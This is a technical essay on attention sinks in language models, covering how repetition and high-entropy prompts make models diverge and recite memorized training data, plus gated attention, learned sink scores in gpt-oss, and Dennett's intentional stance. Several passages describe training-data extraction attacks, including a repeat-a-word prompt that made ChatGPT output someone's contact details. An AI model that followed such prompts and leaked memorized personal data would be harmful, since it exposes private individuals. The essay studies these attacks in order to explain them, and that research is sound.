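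Repeating a word was the least effective of these prompts. Random tokens worked about as well as real text from Wikipedia, and the high-entropy inputs caused recitation twice as often as random tokens in both Llama models and five times as often in OLMo. So, at least in these base models, recitation doesn't require repetition or a run of identical tokens that could become false sinks.

Repeating the end-of-sequence token nearly tests the end-of-text hypothesis directly, because that token is an actual boundary marker. It led to more recitation than a repeated word did, but far less than random tokens. This suggests that starting a new document isn't enough to produce much memorized text. However, many end markers in a row are as unlike normal training text as many copies of "poem". The result also depends on how the software picks each token, and for the high-entropy inputs it always took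 the most likely one. If it did the same after the end markers, the model may have written nearly the same text many times, so 500 attempts would have sampled very few documents.

In the chat version of Llama-2-70B, without additional training, high-entropy inputs led to verbatim recitation in 1.2% of outputs, the same rate as random tokens. Repetition prompts never led to it. Chat training evidently suppressed recitation in this model too, and high-entropy inputs weren't enough to undo that.

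### Whether the rise in entropy is necessary

*Retracing the Past* claims that sustained high entropy is necessary for this kind of recitation but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, because 78% of Llama-2-70B's outputs contained no verbatim copy even when the inputs were selected for high entropy.

The evidence that high entropy is necessary is much weaker. The researchers compared the average entropy over the five tokens before each recited passage with the average over the first five tokens of outputs without one. For random-token prompts, the averages were 6.64 and 6.10 bits, equivalent to about 100 and 69 equally likely choices. For further-trained models given a Wikipedia prompt, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits. The researchers first noticed the pattern with repetition prompts, but neither comparison used them.

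The comparisons also don't separate the effect of recitation from the effect of position. A recited passage can start anywhere in an output, while the control always comes from the beginning, and entropy may vary with position whether or not the model is about to recite. An average also can't show that high entropy is necessary for recitation. A single recited passage with low entropy before it would refute that claim, so the lowest values matter more than the mean.

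The claim can't hold for recitation in general. When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed passages from their openings, it was already well inside a memorized text, so its next-token entropy should have been low. The researchers limit their claim to recitation by a model that hasn't been given part of the passage. In that case, high entropy may simply mean that the prompt leaves many possible ways to begin, some of which lead into memorized passages. Once the model has written the first few words of such a passage, the next word is nearly certain, and the model tends to continue reciting it.

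This would also explain the moderate success of random tokens. It suggests a further test of the end-of-text hypothesis, checking where the recited passages begin in the original documents. If the model has started a new document, the passages should come from the openings more often than by chance. Some examples in *Retracing the Past* do, such as the first sentences of encyclopedia articles on a film and a football World Cup, but there are too few published examples to establish a pattern.

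### How many repeats it takes to form sinks and to diverge

If false sinks cause divergence, they should form before or around the time the model stops repeating. Published measurements seem to contradict this. Sinks formed after about 450 to 4,000 repeats in the four models that Yona and colleagues measured, but ChatGPT often diverged after fewer than 200, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct became unlikely to keep repeating after about 250, and Pythia-12B stopped after 50.

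The prompts for Llama-2-70B contained 50 repeats, and *Retracing the Past* limited outputs in its main tests to 512 tokens. If that limit also applied to the 70B model, the model had processed fewer than 600 repeats when it diverged, whereas Llama-2-7B needed about 1,000 repeats to form sinks. The larger model could have a lower threshold, but nobody has published one for it.

Chance can also end a run early, without any change inside the model, so early divergence isn't good evidence against the sink explanation. The curve for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is more informative because it shows the probability itself collapsing. This happens at 250 repeats, compared with 450 for LLaMA-1-7B, but thresholds among the open models differ by a factor of nine, so a somewhat lower threshold in an OpenAI model would not be surprising.

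The effect of repeating a token also depends on what comes before the repeats. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) gave five models texts of 64 identical tokens without a BOS token. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When they put one different token at the front, that token had massive activations and the repeats after it did not. When the different token came third, the two identical tokens before it had massive activations and the later ones did not.

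*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B and BLOOM: all positions in a repeated-token text had nearly the same statistics and resembled a sink. A repeated token can therefore become a sink immediately when nothing precedes it, but one different token in front can prevent this for at least 60 repeats. The threshold of 1,000 repeats for Llama-2 thus depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

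This could explain why Pythia-12B diverged so early. Pythia's software doesn't add a BOS token by default. If Yona and colleagues gave the model 50 copies of "as" and nothing else, it couldn't distinguish the repeats from a lone token, and sinks could have been present from the start. But in the smaller Pythia-1B, Kiya and colleagues found that the effect was weak and varied with the tokens they chose. The same explanation can't apply to ChatGPT because chat-formatting tokens always precede the user's words.

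A better comparison would use one model and one prompt for both measurements. LLaMA-1-7B is the obvious candidate, because Yona and colleagues measured its sink threshold and Nasr and colleagues tracked how its queries approached that of the BOS token. Plotting the size of the hidden states, the similarity to the BOS token and the probability of another repeat against the number of repeats would show which changes first.

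### The 3D-printing text from Pythia

Yona and colleagues write that models other than ChatGPT also output training data when they diverge. Their main example is the text that Pythia-12B generated after the 50 repeats of "as". They chose Pythia because its training data are public, and they matched the output to an introduction to 3D printing on a website that appears in those data.

They themselves call the output a rephrasing. Both texts explain that 3D printing starts with a digital model, which software then slices into layers. But the longest sequence they share, ignoring quotation marks, is the five words "model is then sliced into", while Nasr and colleagues require a match of 50 tokens. Any model trained on several descriptions of 3D printing could have written the passage without memorizing any of them.

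In the example, Pythia-12B diverged into fluent, unrelated text, but this isn't evidence of verbatim memorization. Pythia models can recite training data, as they did with prompts from Wikipedia. Yona and colleagues could have prompted Pythia with many different repeated words, with and without their patch, and searched its training data for exact matches to the output. That would have tested whether false sinks affect recitation or only affect when the model stops repeating the word.

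## Models designed to work without a sink token

If the attention sink causes both failures, a model without one should keep working when its first tokens leave the cache and be able to repeat a word for thousands of tokens. Developers have built several models designed to work without a sink, mostly for other reasons, such as more stable training. Su and colleagues sort the designs into modified softmax functions, learned attention biases and gates. All of them give a head another way to output nothing, but some leave part of the sink in place, so any test must first check how much attention the first token still gets.

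### Adding one to the denominator

The simplest design comes from Miller's (2023) blog post *Attention Is Off By One*, which proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator. Miller argued that softmax suits a forced choice among alternatives but not attention, where a head should be free to add nothing. If four tokens all score −8, ordinary softmax gives each 25% of the weight. With the added 1, the four together get about 0.13%, and the ratios between their weights stay the same.

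Miller wanted to make models easier to compress. Very large activations are hard to store with few digits, and he blamed them on attention heads that softmax forces to contribute. He said he was 99.44% sure his change would solve the problem, but he ran no experiments. Xiao and colleagues used the same formula for the zero sink in one of their 160-million-parameter models. When the first tokens were removed, that model collapsed far more severely than the ordinary one.

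A more general formula in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests why a fixed 1 may not be enough. It gives each head its own constant *b*:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i-b}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j-b}} .$$

Miller's version is the case *b* = 0. The right-hand side shows that a head with the added 1 could match any other *b*, but only by lowering all its scores by *b*. A learned *b* has the same effect with a single number. Without one, a model like Llama has no simple way to shift all the scores at once, because they are dot products of queries and keys, and Llama adds no constant to either.

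### The learned sink score in gpt-oss

OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned *b*. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as a learned bias in each head's softmax denominator, which allows the head to give no attention to any token. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and 36 layers, and the smaller has 21 billion and 24 layers. Both have 64 heads per layer, so one *b* per head adds only 2,304 parameters to the larger model and 1,536 to the smaller.

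*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the software appends the learned score to the scores of the real tokens, applies the softmax, and discards the extra entry's share before multiplying the weights by the values. The remaining weights add up to less than one. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a learned score of 6 takes 97% of the weight, just as the fourth token did, but no token has to serve as the sink. If another token scores 10 against the query, it gets 98% of the weight and the head is active again.

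The idea was tried earlier in smaller models. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, most of the attention went to these. Gu and colleagues found that such additions work less well when the heads in a layer share them, because the sink then moves back to the first token. OpenAI's design avoids this by giving each head its own score. But according to *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, the developer MiniMax left such a score out of its final design, partly because some heads kept using the first token even with the score.

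### How much of the sink remains in gpt-oss

Researchers disagree about whether gpt-oss still has a sink on its first token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that the learned scores effectively removed both the sink and the massive activations from real tokens. Yet they also say that their attention maps of four models, including gpt-oss, all show sinks to varying degrees. Park and colleagues found that almost no heads in gpt-oss-20b gave the first token more than 30% of their attention.

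*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), however, reports first-token sinks in gpt-oss, with a strength that rises and falls from layer to layer. This is probably because gpt-oss alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to a window of 128 tokens. In a long text, most tokens in the windowed layers can't attend to the first token. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) also measured a first-token sink in gpt-oss. When they altered the model's hidden states in an earlier layer, the sink in a later full-attention layer grew stronger on all 30 new test prompts.

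Differences in measurement help reconcile these results. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged their maps over all layers, which dilutes any sink that exists only in the full-attention layers. Park and colleagues counted only heads whose attention to the sink exceeded a threshold, so their count would miss a sink that takes 20% of a head's attention. Gpt-oss probably retains a weak sink in some layers.

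*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that the sink persists because the learned score has no value vector, so the model still needs the BOS token to add a constant to the hidden states. This explanation is doubtful because, in Gu and colleagues' small models, a learned key with a value vector of zero completely replaced the first token as the sink.

### A gate on each head's output

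Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, leave the softmax alone and change what happens after it. They multiply each head's output *Y* by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here *X* is the current token's normalized hidden state, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function σ keeps each gate between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication, so each entry of the output has its own gate. When the gates are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. The attention weights still add up to one, but the head no longer has to put them on a sink token to keep its output small.

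The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants. They used models with 1.7 billion parameters and models with 15 billion, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. The table gives results for the larger models after training on 400 billion tokens. Its values for the largest activation are averages over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
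|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per entry of each head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gates for all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Independent of the input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

In one layer of the ungated model, the first token received 83% of the attention, and the gate reduced this to 4%.

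The gate in the last row can't fall below 0.5, so it can't switch a head off, and the model kept almost its whole sink. This is good evidence that sinks exist to let heads do nothing. The gate still achieved about half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, so gating also helps for another reason. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute this part of the improvement to the nonlinear step that the gate adds between two matrices that would otherwise act as one.

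Miller rejected an earlier gating proposal because it adds millions of parameters. One gate per head adds 1.6 million parameters to a model of 15 billion, and removes nearly as much of the sink as a gate for every entry, which adds 201 million.

Gating may not work at every scale. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce gating's effect in models of about one million parameters (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). Such small models are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger, and the researchers warn that their results don't predict behavior at full scale.

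### Training stability and long texts

The gate also allowed a higher learning rate. In a trillion-token training run of a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, training broke down for the ungated version at a learning rate of 0.008. The gated version trained normally at that rate and reached a perplexity of 7.08, compared with 7.36 for the ungated model at a lower rate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in the 16-bit format used for training.

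To handle long texts, the 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained further on texts of 32,000 tokens. YaRN, a method that adjusts the rotary encoding without more training, then extended their range to 128,000 tokens. The table gives their scores on RULER.

| Text length | Adjustment | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | None | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 32,000 | YaRN | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | YaRN | 37.5 | 66.6 |
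| 128,000 | YaRN | 31.7 | 58.8 |

At lengths the models had trained on, the gate made almost no difference, so the sink did little harm there. The ungated model fell behind only after the YaRN adjustment, even at 32,000 tokens, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Qiu, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the sink depends on the exact rotation of queries and keys and can't adapt when YaRN changes it, while a gate computed from the hidden state is less sensitive. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from other effects of the gate.

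Some released models now use gates. Qwen3-Next has them, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues found a weaker sink there than in the other models they examined, with no activation above 38.5. In the ungated Qwen3-235B-A22B, some of the first token's activations exceed 1,000. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3 uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a fixed-size running summary instead of a key-value cache.

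### Moving the sink and removing the need for it

Qiu, Huang and colleagues explain all these designs by viewing a sink as a scaling factor that takes up weight in the softmax and so shrinks the contribution of every other token. A learned score has the same effect, but the large number is in the model's parameters instead of in a token. A gate does the scaling directly, so the model no longer needs a large number in the softmax.

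One experiment tested how much models depend on large values by capping the hidden states of 2-billion-parameter models during training. Without a gate, training diverged when the cap was 100 or lower. With a gate, the model trained successfully under a cap of 10, and its loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. The gated model can evidently do without massive activations almost entirely, but it doesn't avoid large values unless they are capped. Both gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next still have a few hidden-state entries that are unusually large in nearly every token, but these entries don't direct attention to any one token.

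Fesser and colleagues found that a gate removes only one type of sink in vision transformers. They trained models with and without gates. With gates, sinks that silence a head fell from 0.25 per image to zero, while sinks that send a shared vector to many tokens rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Registers, which are extra input tokens meant to absorb attention, became sinks of both types.

The increase may not carry over to language models, where the first token can't collect information from the rest of the text. But it is a reason to measure attention to all tokens, since a gated language model could form new sinks at full stops or other later tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues measured attention only to the first token.

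### What to expect when the first tokens are evicted

Half of the layers in gpt-oss, 18 of 36 in the larger model, attend only within a window of 128 tokens, which moves past the first token early in any long text. The larger model still handles texts of up to 131,072 tokens. The learned score helps in these layers because, as *Heads of Security* notes, it stays available wherever the window is.

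This is only a partial test of eviction, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss with these windows and the first token remains visible in the other 18 layers. The learned score may not fully explain the result either, because Gu and colleagues found that small windows during training prevent a sink from forming even with ordinary softmax. A full test would also evict the first tokens from the full-attention layers. Park and colleagues' cache experiments on gpt-oss-20b came close, but every method they compared kept the first token.

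Qiu, Wang and colleagues don't report an eviction test for their gated models. Under the earlier formula for eviction, removing the first token would multiply the other attention weights by 5.9 in the layer where the ungated model puts 83% of its attention on that token. In the same layer of the gated model, the first token gets 4% of the attention, and the factor would be 1.04.

An average of 4.8% could still mean that one head in twenty gives nearly all its attention to the first token. Even then, the gate should limit the damage, because an idle head's gate is closed and little of its changed output reaches the hidden state.

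Gated models should therefore keep working after their first tokens are evicted, but this can't be assumed, because Xiao and colleagues' zero-sink model collapsed. The best test would compare a gated model with its ungated counterpart. If only the ungated model collapsed, that would be very strong evidence that losing the sink causes the failure. If both collapsed, something other than the redistributed weight must break window attention. If neither did, the test would show little, because Falcon and Pythia also work without their first tokens, even though they use ordinary softmax.

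### What to expect from long repetitions

Qiu, Wang and colleagues don't report a repetition test either, so predictions about how their models handle repetition have to come from theory. According to the convergence theorem, the last token in a long run of one repeated token ends up in nearly the same state as that token alone. The theorem has different consequences for the two designs.

The convergence argument still holds when a model gates its attention output. In the first layer, every copy of the token has the same hidden state as the lone token, so it also has the same gate. The gate multiplies both attention outputs by the same numbers, none larger than 1, so it cannot increase the difference between them. In later layers, the gates converge along with the hidden states.

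Repeated tokens converge to a different state in a gated model than in Llama-2. In Llama-2, a lone token is a sink with massive activations, so the repeated tokens become false sinks. In a gated model, the first token has only modest activations and attracts little attention. A long run of repeated tokens should therefore make the model lose track of the instruction without creating strong false sinks. This makes it possible to test whether divergence comes from losing the instruction or from the false sinks, which occur together in Llama-2. The sink-neuron patch also separates these two explanations, but it requires changing a trained model.

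With a learned sink score, the theorem fails in its usual form. Suppose the token has the vector *v* and a score of *s* with itself, and again leave out the value matrix. The attention outputs for the lone token and for the last of *n* copies are

$$\text{alone: } \frac{e^{s}}{e^{b}+e^{s}}\,v, \qquad \text{after } n \text{ copies: } \frac{n\,e^{s}}{e^{b}+n\,e^{s}}\,v ,$$

ignoring the prefix, whose weight vanishes as the run gets longer. The output after many copies approaches the full *v*, while the lone token's output stays at a fixed fraction of it. With *s* = 0 and *b* = 8, the lone token passes on 0.03% of *v*. The last of 1,000 copies passes on 25%, and the last of 10,000 passes on 77%. The repeated token thus moves away from the lone token instead of toward it.

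How much this protects gpt-oss depends on its learned scores. If *b* is 5 lower than *s*, the lone token already passes on more than 99% of *v*, and the two states converge almost as they do in Llama-2. The windows could speed this up, because after 128 repeats a windowed layer attends only to copies, and the prefix has no direct influence there. The weights are public, so anyone could compare the first layer's learned scores with the scores of repeated tokens.

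A repetition test on gpt-oss alone would be hard to interpret. If the model kept repeating, the cause could be the absence of false sinks or the failure of the states to converge. If it stopped, the cause might be the remaining first-token sink, or the model might have ended a pointless task, as chat models often do.

The matched models from the gating study would give a clearer answer, because they share their training data and differ mainly in the gate. Researchers could measure the probability of another repeat in both models, as Nasr and colleagues did for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Suppose this probability collapses in the ungated model for one-token words but not for two-token words. If the gated model keeps repeating both kinds of word, false sinks are very likely the cause of the collapse. If it fails on the same words after a similar number of repeats, losing the instruction is enough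 to cause divergence, and the sink in Llama-2 only accompanies it. Both models should still lose count of their repeats, because that error also occurs in networks that have never learned to form a sink.

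## Predicting the two failures from a model's apparent goals

Most people who use a chat model know nothing about sink neurons or key-value caches. They predict its answers by assuming that it wants to help and believes what it has read in the conversation, and this usually works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. If this simpler method would have predicted either failure, the details of the sink would be less important. Neither Dennett nor the researchers who studied the failures compare them with what the stance would predict, so the goal-based predictions in the following paragraphs are inferences from his definitions.

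### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone might predict the next move of a chess computer, and describes three methods.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine prints its move, but this would take an enormous amount of work. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and predicts from what each part is meant to do, assuming that it works. This is how one predicts that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as a routine that generates strategies.

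Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the machine works as designed and that its design is optimal. They then work out which move is most rational, given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict any other way.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turns this into a procedure. One works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. As a rule, one assumes it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available.

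He doesn't expect the method to predict exact behavior. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, and it is already useful to narrow them to the perhaps half a dozen that have anything to recommend them. By this standard, the intentional stance should at least predict whether ChatGPT writes book reviews, though it need not predict which ones.

Dennett also excludes predictions made by fitting beliefs and desires to behavior we already expect. For example, we could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. But we already knew it would stay put, so assigning it this belief and desire doesn't help us predict its behavior.

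In 1971, Dennett said the predictions did not depend on whether the computer really had beliefs. By 1981, he held that any system whose behavior this method predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. The comparison here concerns how well the method predicts, so it needs only the weaker 1971 view.

### A reader who forgets the opening

Llama-2 is a base model, so the natural goal to ascribe to it is to continue text plausibly. Its beliefs would come from the text still in the cache, and evicting text would amount to forgetting it. The model should then do badly on questions about the evicted text but otherwise continue as plausibly as before.

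As predicted, Llama-2 couldn't answer questions about lines that had left its cache. But the second half of the prediction is wrong, because without its first tokens Llama-2 predicted even the next word badly. Keeping four line breaks restored its predictions, even though line breaks carry no information about a book and shouldn't help a reader.

When an intentional prediction fails, Dennett observes, we usually revise our view of what the agent knows or wants before we question its rationality. That revision doesn't help here. We can't attribute the failure to confusion about text that starts in the middle of a story, because the model stays fluent when recomputation starts from the same recent tokens. The available text and the task are the same in both cases, so an account based on beliefs and goals has to predict the same result for both. The two methods differ in how the software produced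 the stored keys and values, which isn't something a reader could believe or want.

### An assistant asked to repeat a word

A helpful assistant asked to repeat a word forever might comply, decline, or stop after a while and explain why. ChatGPT did roughly this when the word had several tokens, either complying or replying that endless repetition wouldn't be productive. It also behaved like an assistant in the baseline test by Nasr and colleagues, which asked it to write out a meaningless string and continue. It copied the string, greeted the user and offered help.

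Later refusals are weaker evidence for the intentional stance. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reports that OpenAI's service began to flag requests for endless repetition as violations of its terms and content policy. A refusal may reflect a rule that OpenAI added around the model rather than the model's judgment that the task is pointless.

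The intentional stance doesn't explain why a one-token word leads to unrelated text while a two-token word doesn't. Three additional assumptions might seem to help.

One possible explanation for why the model stops repeating a one-token word is that it forgets the instruction as the repeats push it further back. But a two-token word pushes the instruction back faster, so the model should forget it after fewer repeats. Another explanation is that the model gets bored, but boredom should affect both kinds of word. Ascribing boredom only when the word has one token would, as with the lectern, describe behavior we already know about without helping us predict it.

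The third assumption is better because it at least makes the two tasks different. Dennett lets the predictor take account of an agent's senses, and a language model receives tokens. To such an agent, a repeated one-token word would look like A A A A and a repeated two-token word like A B A B. But an agent that wants to repeat what it sees has no reason to find the first pattern harder. The right prediction requires the further assumption that long runs of identical tokens disturb the model, which is a fact about how the model works rather than about its goals.

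The failure is even clearer in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If its goal is to continue the text plausibly, the probability of another repeat should stay high or rise, because every repeat of a word is more evidence that another will follow. For one-token words, the probability eventually collapses instead.

### What a model seems to know

The recited training data raise a separate problem about what a model seems to know. In one example, Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT an encyclopedia passage about the BBC that broke off just before the number of staff, and asked it to continue. They chose this passage because they could show that ChatGPT had memorized it. ChatGPT apologized and replied that the user hadn't provided the complete information. A reader would naturally take this to mean that it didn't know the number.

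Under Dennett's rule about experience, we would ascribe the information to ChatGPT, but its answer suggests that it doesn't know it. Dennett expects such conflicts. He argues that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. For predicting recitation, asking which prompts produce the passage is more useful than asking whether ChatGPT "knows" it.

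A model's apparent desires don't help predict this failure either. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a model related to ChatGPT, to refuse some kinds of request, including ones connected with extracting training data. ChatGPT usually seemed to protect personal information, as one might have predicted from that training. But a request unrelated to personal information made it write out someone's email signature and contact details.

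The Daily Beast's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Went Completely Off the Rails for Hours* describes a night when ChatGPT gave rambling or repetitive answers to ordinary questions and users wrote that it had "lost its mind". They hadn't asked it to repeat a word, so the episode isn't evidence about divergence, but it shows that a mental description can lose its predictive value when behavior stops making sense. Dennett notes that we sometimes give up the intentional stance toward people whose behavior has become too unpredictable, and look for regularities in their responses instead. Someone who says ChatGPT has lost its mind has stopped assuming it is rational but hasn't identified any such regularity, so they can't use that description to predict which prompts will cause trouble.

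### Whether the stance was meant for breakdowns

A defender of Dennett could reply that he never claimed the intentional stance would predict failures like these. Dennett says that it works "not perfectly", because no agent is free of fatigue, malfunction or design flaws. To predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do, he says, one should return to the physical stance. Similarly, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argues in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, so demanding that they apply in every possible state of the world destroys them unjustly.

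This defense is right that the two failures don't make it a mistake to predict a chat model's everyday answers from its apparent goals. But the failures do raise the question of which stance to use for them, and Dennett's remark that only the physical stance can predict malfunctions is misleading here. As far as anyone knows, the chips that ran Llama-2 and ChatGPT worked normally, and the software multiplied the matrices correctly. The failures are closer to what Dennett calls "design weaknesses and lapses", which he lists separately from malfunctions and which also make intentional predictions fail.

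The design stance fits the work on sinks well. Yona and colleagues set out to describe the algorithm behind the repetition failure and the parts of the network that carry it out. They explain what each part does and leave out the physics of the chips.

But nobody at Meta designed the sink, so its function needs some basis other than a designer's intentions. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish a version of the design stance that also takes the intentional stance toward a designer from one that doesn't. Only the second can apply to a circuit that arose in training. Dennett uses the design stance for kidneys and plants, so he evidently doesn't require a human designer.

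It can be unclear whether part of a model has failed when there are no designer's intentions to consult. If the first layer's function is to mark the first token of a text, it malfunctions when it marks the thousandth "poem". If its function is to mark any token that attends only to tokens like itself, it works correctly in both cases. The second description is less natural, but it predicts the failure, while the first only classifies it as a malfunction.

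Dennett's own conditions for using the intentional stance also suggest that it may not predict these failures well. He says the stance should work where we have reason to expect a good design. For creatures on another planet, natural selection would be such a reason, because it favors suitable responses to at least the more common events in their environment. Training plays a similar role for a language model, but mainly for the kinds of text it was trained on. A cache that has lost its first tokens, or a word repeated a thousand times, is far outside that range. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* similarly argues that predictions for unfamiliar conditions need further assumptions, for example about a system's internal workings or the tendencies that training gives it.

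Someone who knew this would have trusted the intentional stance less in both cases. That counts in the warning's favor, but the warning is too general to predict either failure. It applies equally to two-token words and to Falcon and Pythia, where the failures didn't occur.

### What the mechanism predicted before the test

It would be unfair to compare predictions from goals, made without looking at the results, with a mechanism that researchers worked out afterwards. Nobody predicted either failure from the mechanism. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no explanation for the difference between one-token and longer words. The circuit published two years later explains the difference well, but because the difference was already known, the explanation should count for less than a successful prediction.

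Researchers also seem to have predicted other consequences of the mechanism before testing them, though the order isn't certain because a finished paper doesn't record everything they tried. Xiao and colleagues expected a model trained with a dedicated sink token to need only that token as a sink in its cache, and it did. From the circuit, Yona and colleagues inferred that some pairs of different tokens could produce false sinks and that blocking a sink neuron should let a model keep repeating. Their limited evidence supports both inferences. Thinking about an assistant's apparent goals seems unlikely to have led anyone to these experiments.

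The mechanistic explanation also failed to predict that repeating "dust" would not form sinks in Llama-2. The word may simply need more repeats, but until someone tests longer sequences, that explanation is as ad hoc as saying that a lectern stays put because it wants to.

The goal-based and mechanistic accounts predict different effects of the instruction, so an experiment could compare them. Researchers could give Mistral-7B-Instruct, which forms false sinks, a strong reason to continue, such as a warning that stopping early would ruin a medical trial. A control prompt would contain irrelevant text of the same length, because a longer prefix takes more repeats to lose its influence. If the model stops because of something like a judgment about the task, the warning should delay the collapse for one-token words. If false sinks cause the collapse, it should come after about the same number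 of repeats with either prompt.
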